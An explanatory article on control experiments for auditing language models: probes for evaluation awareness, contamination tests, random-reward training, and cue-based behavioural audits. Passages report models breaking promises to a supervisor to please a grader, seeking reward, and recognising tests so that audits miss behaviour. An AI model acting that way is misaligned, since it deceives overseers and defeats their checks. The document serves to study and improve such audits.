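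This control shows that the probe's direction is unusual, but not that it is specific to evaluation. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the matched pairs make the probe unlikely to have picked up these differences. That is a good argument about how the direction was built, but the direction could still happen to correlate with something like formal language, which would then separate the test prompts.

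This concern is borne out by one of their own results. In the middle layers of Nemotron-49B, with scores averaged over all tokens, the AUC on MASK was about 0.3. The orientation that fitted two other benchmarks was reversed for MASK, which should not happen if the direction represented evaluation.

The sign can also be ambiguous for technical reasons. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) built its direction from activations on answer tokens but averaged its scores over prompt tokens, so it warns against reading the sign naively. If an analyst counts an AUC of 0.3 as a success as well as 0.7, the same rule needs to apply to the random directions.

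Together, the two studies give modest evidence that language models represent a difference between evaluation and ordinary use that is not just a difference in layout. Neither study tested many independent sources in both classes and both formats.

### Explanations of random networks

Another way to test a probe is to apply it to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing thousands of regions.

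The paper gives a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple testing would remove the individual correlations, as it does for the salmon, but the probe would still succeed because an untrained network turns different words into different activations. A probe can therefore learn that the pattern produced by "terrible" goes with negative reviews.

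The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with random ones instead of with chance:

1. Choose a measure of success, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Apply the whole analysis to the trained network.
3. Give the same architecture new random weights, repeat the analysis, and do this B times.
4. Calculate the p-value from the rank of the trained network's result among the random ones, as in a permutation test.

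An appendix applies the test to three kinds of published probing results, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.

The third case concerns an earlier claim that language models contain a map of the world, based on a linear probe that can predict a place's coordinates from its name. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the probe explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates from the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. When the layers above the trained embeddings were random, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings and, by the final layers,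 clearly better than the random ones. So the model's layers add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew steadily in later layers, so a larger study might have found a significant difference. For parts of speech, the paper notes that much of the information is already in the words themselves, so the other layers contain it too, but training did not measurably add to it.

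### Which question each control answers

The controls differ in what they randomise or hold constant, so passing one says little about the others.

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among all prompts | Does anything in the activations predict the label? |
| A random label for each word | How well could the probe do by memorising words? |
| Labels shuffled within groups | Does the probe use anything besides the recorded confounder? |
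| Random weights throughout | Did training make the property easier to read? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Random direction | Is the probe's direction better than an arbitrary one? |
| Crossed format | Does the probe still work when format does not predict the label? |
| Held-out source | Does the probe work on datasets it could not have learned to recognise? |

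Devbunova's standard probe would easily pass the first test, since benchmark questions differ from chat messages. It might fail the comparison with a random-weight network, because an untrained network probably also preserves the difference between a multiple-choice question and a chat message. But if training made format easier to decode from the network's activations, the probe would pass that test too, even if it detected only format. Ruling this out requires prompts that separate format from context.

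Some controls are uninformative for particular methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among the controls that are easy to run. A rotation mixes the units but preserves the distances between the prompts' activations, so a standard linear probe retrained on rotated activations would score essentially the same. Rotations are more useful for testing claims about single units.

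The random-weight test's null hypothesis, that the trained network is one more draw from the random networks, is also easy to reject for uninteresting reasons. Training changes the scale and arrangement of all the activations, which could make many properties easier to decode, including ones the model doesn't use. Running a control task on both the trained and the random networks would help, because if training makes properties easier to decode in general, accuracy on random labels should rise too.

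### From representation to use

A probe that passes every test in the table shows only that the model encodes a property. Training could make the property easy to read as a side effect of learning something else. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's scores with how strongly each model's written reasoning indicated that the model was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the best result from random directions.

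Evidence that a model uses what it represents has to come from changing its activations and observing the output. Nayan and colleagues added their evaluation direction to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This lowered the AUC of the model's own judgements about transcripts by up to 0.123, whereas a random vector of matched size changed it by 0.009. Heidari and colleagues made models mention tests more often by pushing activations towards the evaluation side of a direction, even though that direction had barely predicted such remarks.

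These experiments show that the directions can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on them, since the added vector may push the activations well outside their usual range. The experiments also do not show what a direction represents. If a direction mixes evaluation with formal language, either component could have caused the change, and comparison with a random vector cannot identify which, because a random vector contains neither. A better control would be a direction built from pairs of prompts that differ in format but not in context.

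Removing information can also be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, a 0 or a 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off A does not change the output, because B still carries the input, so an analyst might conclude that the network does not use A. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. An analyst who removes a property and sees no effect should therefore also try setting it to the wrong value.

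## Controls for claims about how a language model behaves

A probe tests what a model encodes, but many claims about language models concern their behaviour, for example that a model defers to authority or has memorised a benchmark. An auditor can directly test whether a model relies on a suspected cue by adding the cue to a prompt and removing it, with everything else unchanged. An epidemiologist studying a vaccine lacks this option because they cannot decide who gets vaccinated.

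### Adding a cue to the prompt

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model defers to experts. The auditor takes 200 four-option questions, picks a wrong option for each, and runs every question twice, once unchanged and once with a cue naming that option, such as "My professor thinks it is C". An answer moves towards the cue if the model picks the named option only when the cue is present, and away from it if the model picks that option only when the cue is absent. In this example, 30 answers move towards the cue, 12 move away and 158 do neither.

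The null hypothesis is that the two versions of each question are exchangeable, so each of the 42 changes is equally likely to go either way. The one-sided p-value of the sign test is therefore the chance of at least 30 heads in 42 fair coin tosses, which is 0.004. The other 158 questions don't affect the p-value, but they are included in the effect size. The cue raised the share of answers matching the named option by 18/200, or 9 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 15).

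The professor cue may not cause the whole effect. Any extra sentence can distract a model, and since every cue names a wrong option, a distracted model will pick the named option more often. The negative control is a placebo edit, a meaningless sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "My professor thinks it is cold". Suppose the placebo moves 20 answers towards the named option and 14 away. That is not significant (p = 0.20), but it doesn't show that the placebo has no effect, so the auditor should compare the cue with the placebo directly. If 27 answers move towards the named option and 15 away in that comparison, the net change is 12 answers (p = 0.04), instead of the 18 measured against the unedited questions. A third of the apparent effect therefore came from adding a sentence of any kind.

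Choosing the named option at random from all four would also solve this problem. If the sentence's content had no effect on the model's answers, they would then match the named option a quarter of the time, however much the sentence's presence disrupted them. But this works only if the cue points to one of several possible answers, and an auditor who measures accuracy or refusals still needs the placebo.

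Irrelevant text can have large effects. The web page *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with the default prompt on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The researchers chose this prompt because its effect was large, so a typical placebo edit will have a much smaller effect.

### Repeated samples and shared templates

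Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an answer can change even if the prompt doesn't. This noise is equally likely to move answers in either direction, so it makes the sign test less powerful but still valid. The auditor can reduce the noise by running each version ten times and comparing the averages. The auditor still has 200 differences, each more precise, not 2,000 independent ones, because ten answers to one question form a block, like recordings of one person.

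Questions that share a template form blocks too. Suppose the 200 questions come from ten templates of 20 questions each, and the model reacts to the cue more strongly in some templates than in others. If the shifts of two questions from the same template correlate at only 0.1, the variance of the average shift is 2.9 times as large as for independent questions (1 + 19 × 0.1). The p-value then rises from 0.004 to about 0.05.

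A safer test swaps the "with cue" and "without cue" labels for a whole template at a time. With ten templates, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements, so the p-value can be as low as 0.001. With four templates, there are only 16, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.06, however many questions each template produces.

### Exam wording and GPT-OSS-20B

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) ran paired prompts on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. One version of each task was worded like an exam and the other like an ordinary request, and the model answered both versions at medium and high reasoning effort. With 50 maths runs per condition, the exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters. Accuracy rose by 2 points at medium effort and 12 at high effort. The share of replies that contained only the answer fell by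 about 40 points.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the changes in the model's behavior between the exam and ordinary versions of a task to evaluation awareness. But the exam version also asked the model to show its work, while the ordinary version asked for only the answer. A model unaware that it was being tested would produce the same pattern by following instructions. In the citation task, the exam version required exactly three references, while the ordinary version allowed the model to give none. The study includes no placebo edit.

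A cleaner comparison in the same study used identical maths problems with prompts that praised either caution or confidence. Both prompts contain praise, so each is a partial control for the other. At high effort, the model got 19 of 24 problems right when the prompt praised caution and 16 when it praised confidence. Even if only three results changed, all in the same direction, the one-sided p-value would be 1/8. The study fixed the random seed, which makes each run repeatable but doesn't remove luck from the comparison, because changing the prompt changes the word probabilities and the same random numbers can then select different words.

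To isolate the effect of test awareness, the auditor could keep the instructions identical and change only one sentence, for example from "Your answer will go to an examiner" to "Your answer will go to a customer." A third version with a neutral sentence would serve as the placebo.

### Rewritten questions and a private control bank

The cue can also be the exact wording of a published question. A model that saw the question in training may do better on that wording than on a new version of the question. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) presents an audit that is based on this comparison and needs no access to the training data.

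The researchers drew 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A language model wrote two new versions of each. The new maths problems had different names and sentences but the same numbers and answer. The new science questions were reworded but kept the same four options. For each question, they subtracted the tested model's average score on the two rewrites from its score on the original.

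The average of these differences, Δ, has two parts:

Δ = τ + b

Here τ is the advantage from having seen the original, and b is the gap that rewriting alone would cause in a model that had never seen it, for example because the new wording is clumsier. b can be large. Opoku and Banahene cite a study of another benchmark, HellaSwag, in which models that had not seen the questions scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases.

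To estimate b, they wrote 60 maths and 40 science questions that had never been published, each with a first version and two rewrites. No model can have seen these questions, so any gap between versions must come from the wording or from chance. The gap in this control bank, b_C, may still differ from the gap in the benchmark. The researchers therefore assume that the two differ by at most ρ, which they set to 2 points in the main analysis. If the interval for Δ runs from L to U and the interval for b_C runs from L_C to U_C, the interval for τ runs from

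L − U_C − ρ to U − L_C + ρ

One of the models, SmolLM2-1.7B, scored 47.5% on the original maths problems and 43.0% on the rewrites, a gap of 4.5 points. Its gap in the control bank was zero. For 95% confidence in the combined result, each part needs a 97.5% interval, which is ±6.6 points for the benchmark and ±13.6 for the bank. Adding these margins and the 2-point allowance gives 4.5 ± 22.2, or −17.7 to +26.7. The data are therefore compatible with both no advantage and a very large one.

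The researchers decided in advance to report an advantage only if the intervals for Δ and τ both excluded zero. None of the five open models met this condition on either benchmark. The table gives Δ in percentage points with the half-width of its 95% interval.

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +1.5 ± 4.5 | +1.8 ± 4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +4.5 ± 5.8 | +1.5 ± 19.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.8 ± 3.5 | −0.3 ± 19.2 |
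| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.5 ± 5.5 | −0.8 ± 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 ± 4.7 | +3.3 ± 3.6 |

The two widest intervals use a more conservative formula, which the researchers applied when fewer than 30 of the 200 questions showed any gap.

In the first run, a limit on answer length cut off up to 41% of a model's maths answers. With a higher limit, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the original problems rose from 71% to 93%, but there was still no sign of an advantage in any model.

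The control bank was too small for the rule to detect effects reliably. In simulations, the rule detected a planted 10-point advantage in 5% of maths audits and 11% of science audits. The interval for Δ alone excluded zero in 96% of maths audits and 100% of science audits, but that interval cannot distinguish exposure from clumsy rewriting. With 800 benchmark questions and 200 control questions, the rule would detect the same advantage in 58% of maths audits and 87% of science audits.

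Ignoring the uncertainty in the bank's result would be worse. On the 40 science control questions, SmolLM2-1.7B happened to score 8.8 points higher on the rewrites. An analyst who treated that figure as exact would subtract it and find a significant advantage for the published wording. When the researchers scored the letter each model wrote instead of the option probabilities, the gap on the same questions was 8.8 points in the opposite direction.

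### Leaking the questions on purpose

Opoku and Banahene also ran a positive control. They fine-tuned four small models, with four random seeds each, on the original wording of 100 of the 200 maths problems and kept the other 100 for comparison. The table gives the gain on the leaked problems minus the change on the others, in percentage points.

| Model | Leaked wording | Paraphrases not seen in training | Gap between them |
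|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, 76% of the gain from the leak carried over to paraphrases (95% interval 50% to 113%). An audit that compares originals with paraphrases subtracts this shared gain, so it can detect only the remaining 6 points. For StableLM, it would detect no advantage, although the leak had raised the score by 18 points.

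The average combines different effects. In its first training run, OLMo-2-1B became 34 points worse on the problems it was not trained on, so much of its "gain" is protection from forgetting. The models were also small and the leak was concentrated, so the 76% is only a rough guide to what happens when a large model is accidentally trained on a benchmark.

The failure was even clearer on the science questions. Leaking each question with the text of its correct option raised StableLM's accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 points on the rewrites. The rewrites kept the options unchanged, so the model could still recognise the memorised answer. Rewording the options too reduced the gain to about 20 points. Fine-tuning without the leak changed the result by at most 2 points, so the training procedure alone did not create these gains.

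An earlier attempt had lowered accuracy on the leaked questions because the training text ended with the letter of the answer, while the scoring method compared the text of the options. A check the researchers had set in advance caught this. Without it, they might have concluded that the audit had missed a successful leak.

To serve as a negative control, the private bank must share the benchmark's bias, meaning that rewriting must cause about the same gap in both. The allowance ρ is a guess at how badly this condition fails. The condition could fail because a language model wrote the bank's first versions, while people wrote the published questions.

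The rewritten questions fail the other condition. They should be as difficult as the originals but unaffected by the leak, yet the leak raises scores on both sets.

This weakens the null results considerably. For Phi-3-mini on maths, the interval for Δ has an upper end of about 5 points. If 76% of a leak's effect carries over to paraphrases, a Δ of 5 points would correspond to a total advantage of about 22 points. The interval for the 76% estimate extends past 100%, so the audit cannot set an upper limit on the total advantage.

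Using different real tasks as controls avoids the paraphrase problem but creates others. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the files that a bug fix would change, given only the bug description. They paired tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, with similar fixes outside the benchmark from the same software projects. They dropped pairs in which either description revealed a file name, and after one other exclusion, 100 of 199 pairs remained.

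GPT-4.1 named a correct file in its first three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap was −3 to +23 points, or −13 to +33 when the researchers accounted for the pairs coming from only ten projects. The controls were also public, so the model may have seen them, which would shrink the gap, but the benchmark's makers had selected tasks with clear descriptions, which could widen it.

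Yang and colleagues also planned to test whether models could reproduce lines of the original fixes. But they could not establish that their scoring program reliably detected reproduced lines, so they drew no conclusion from its results.

### Shuffling the order of a benchmark

The order in which a benchmark lists its questions is a better-controlled cue than their wording. If its makers shuffled the questions before publishing them, the published order is one random order among many, and a model that never saw the file has no reason to favour it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a permutation test:

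1. Join all the questions in the published order and record the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and record the log-probability of each shuffled text.
3. If k of the shuffled texts are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

Exchangeability here follows from how the benchmark was made. In CleanScore, an auditor could also shuffle which version of a question counts as the original, but that test would be invalid if rewriting made a question slightly harder.

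The basic test needs a huge number of shuffles to reach a very small p-value, so Oren and colleagues also divided the benchmark into 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. In each block, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks was above zero. This version assumes that the questions are independent, and it is only approximately valid, provided there are enough blocks.

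As a positive control, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten shuffled test sets. Both versions of the test detected all seven test sets that appeared at least 10 times, and neither detected any of the three that appeared once. For 1,000 questions repeated 10 times, the p-value was 0.009 with 100 ordinary shuffles and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with the block version. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

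Many real benchmarks were never shuffled. Their questions may be numbered, or near-duplicates may appear together, so even an uncontaminated model can assign the original order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues therefore ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers, and on GPT-2, which predates MMLU, one of the benchmarks. The test flagged at least one of these two models on 14 of MMLU's 57 files, so the researchers excluded those files. Among the other benchmarks, the only small p-value was 0.001 for Mistral-7B on an easier set of ARC questions, which is borderline after correction for multiple testing.

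*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the test with a threshold of 0.001 and flagged every open model it tested except the base version of Gemma. This could mean that contamination was widespread or that the order of some benchmarks was not exchangeable. The negative result for Gemma is some evidence against the second explanation, since an unusually natural order should also be more probable under that model than a shuffled one.

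The test requires the log-probability of a text that the auditor supplies, which many commercial services do not provide. It also detects only memory of the order of the questions, so a model could have learned every answer and still pass if the questions entered the training data separately or in another order. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the file, but not how much this raised its score. Opoku and Banahene nevertheless recommend the test to auditors who want positive evidence of exposure, because their own audit cannot distinguish exposure from a mismatch in wording.

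### Rewarding answers at random

Negative controls can also test claims about what training has taught a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, a program rewards the attempts whose final answers are correct, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. To test whether a rise in the model's test scores comes from learning from correct answers, a negative control assigns the rewards at random instead.

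Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore did not require rewards with any information about the answers.

Other models reacted differently. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards helped Llama and OLMo 2 little or made them worse. Even for the Qwen model, the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

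- **Existing habits.** The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* blames clipping, a limit on how much each update can change the model. Clipping can strengthen behaviours that the model already favours, even if the rewards are random. One such behaviour in the Qwen models is reasoning in computer code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, its frequency rose from about 65% to over 90%.
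- **Memorised answers.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore attributes the gains to contamination, and found stable gains on newly generated problems only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with random rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers.
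- **Model strength.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small and that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on artificial arithmetic problems too, so contamination cannot be the whole explanation. They also trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the answers, while the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves.

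Another control replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. So the instruction alone can be enough for training to bring out an ability the model already has.

The best runs can be misleading, though. One run in the first experiment ended at 80%, but its group gained only 4.5 points on average. Picking a run by its test accuracy also uses the correct answers, which the random rewards were supposed to exclude.

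For an auditor, the evidence that a model learned from correct rewards is the difference between the two kinds of training in that model, averaged over several runs. In the Qwen example, that difference is 7.7 points, while the full gain with correct rewards is 29.1.

### Separating the grader's wishes from the developer's

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, and the developer's wishes are then a perfect confounder. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the grader's approval from the developer's wishes by changing what models believe.

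The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a grader's preference as fact. The preferences were stylistic, such as for one of two equivalent ways to build a list in Python. A model that adopts the style the grader is said to prefer may be optimizing for the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like the same style.

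This problem appeared in pilot experiments on models that the researchers had trained to please one known authority. The measure failed this positive control because the models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which EU law required a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership must want that style too.

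The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants style f and users want the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(users want f, grader wants the opposite)

where R is how often the model uses f. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with fictional EU laws, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

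The new measure mostly identified the right authority in the models with known loyalties. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four test environments. Redwood Research had trained two further models to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

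Højmark and colleagues then tested four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. As training progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader over each of the other authorities. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which is evidence that the later models were not simply better at absorbing the documents.

Another version of the experiment tested honesty instead of style. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks while the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. For an early version of o3, the figures were 40% and 24%.

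In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. In a before-and-after comparison, this drop would have looked like an effect of the belief about the grader. Comparing the two copies with each other cancels out the drop they share.

The error bars are calculated as if the roughly 300 attempts by each fine-tuned copy were independent, so they leave out variation between fine-tuning runs. In CleanScore, results on unseen paraphrases varied by up to 16 points between training seeds of the same model. Variation of that size could explain the 16-point gap for the early version of o3, but not the 78-point gap for the late one.

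### Null results when a model recognises the test

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt, partly because models can recognise such prompts as tests. In one transcript, a model chose to follow the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward this. In another, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The researchers selected these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts show that the problem occurs but not how often.

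Randomising a cue does not prevent this, because a model may recognise the prompt as a test with or without the cue. The comparison is then valid for tests but may not hold in ordinary use. Suppose a model follows a cue in 20% of the prompts it takes to be real, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of an auditor's prompts, the cue will change only 2% of its answers, or 4 out of 200. If noise moves another 12 answers in each direction, a sign test at the 5% level will detect the cue less than a fifth of the time.

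The auditor could analyse only the prompts that the model does not seem to recognise as tests. It is safer to judge recognition from the version without the cue, and to keep or drop both versions together, because the cue may itself make a prompt look more like a test. If it does, removing prompts based on their cued versions would leave two groups that are no longer comparable. The auditor could also add the cue to prompts from real use, although evaluation-awareness probes are not yet reliable enough to confirm that a model takes them as real.

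Changing a model's beliefs through training has a similar weakness. Højmark and colleagues found no clear cases in which a model doubted the invented documents, but they warn that more capable models might notice the change and hide their preferences. They also had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measure worked. They write that a null result in a new model could therefore mean either that the model was not seeking reward or that the method had failed.

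A positive control can rule out some of these failures. If an auditor trains a copy of the model to follow the cue and the audit still finds nothing, the audit is too weak. But the copy was not trained to hide that it follows the cue, so an audit that detects this behavior in the copy could still miss it in a model that behaves differently when tested.
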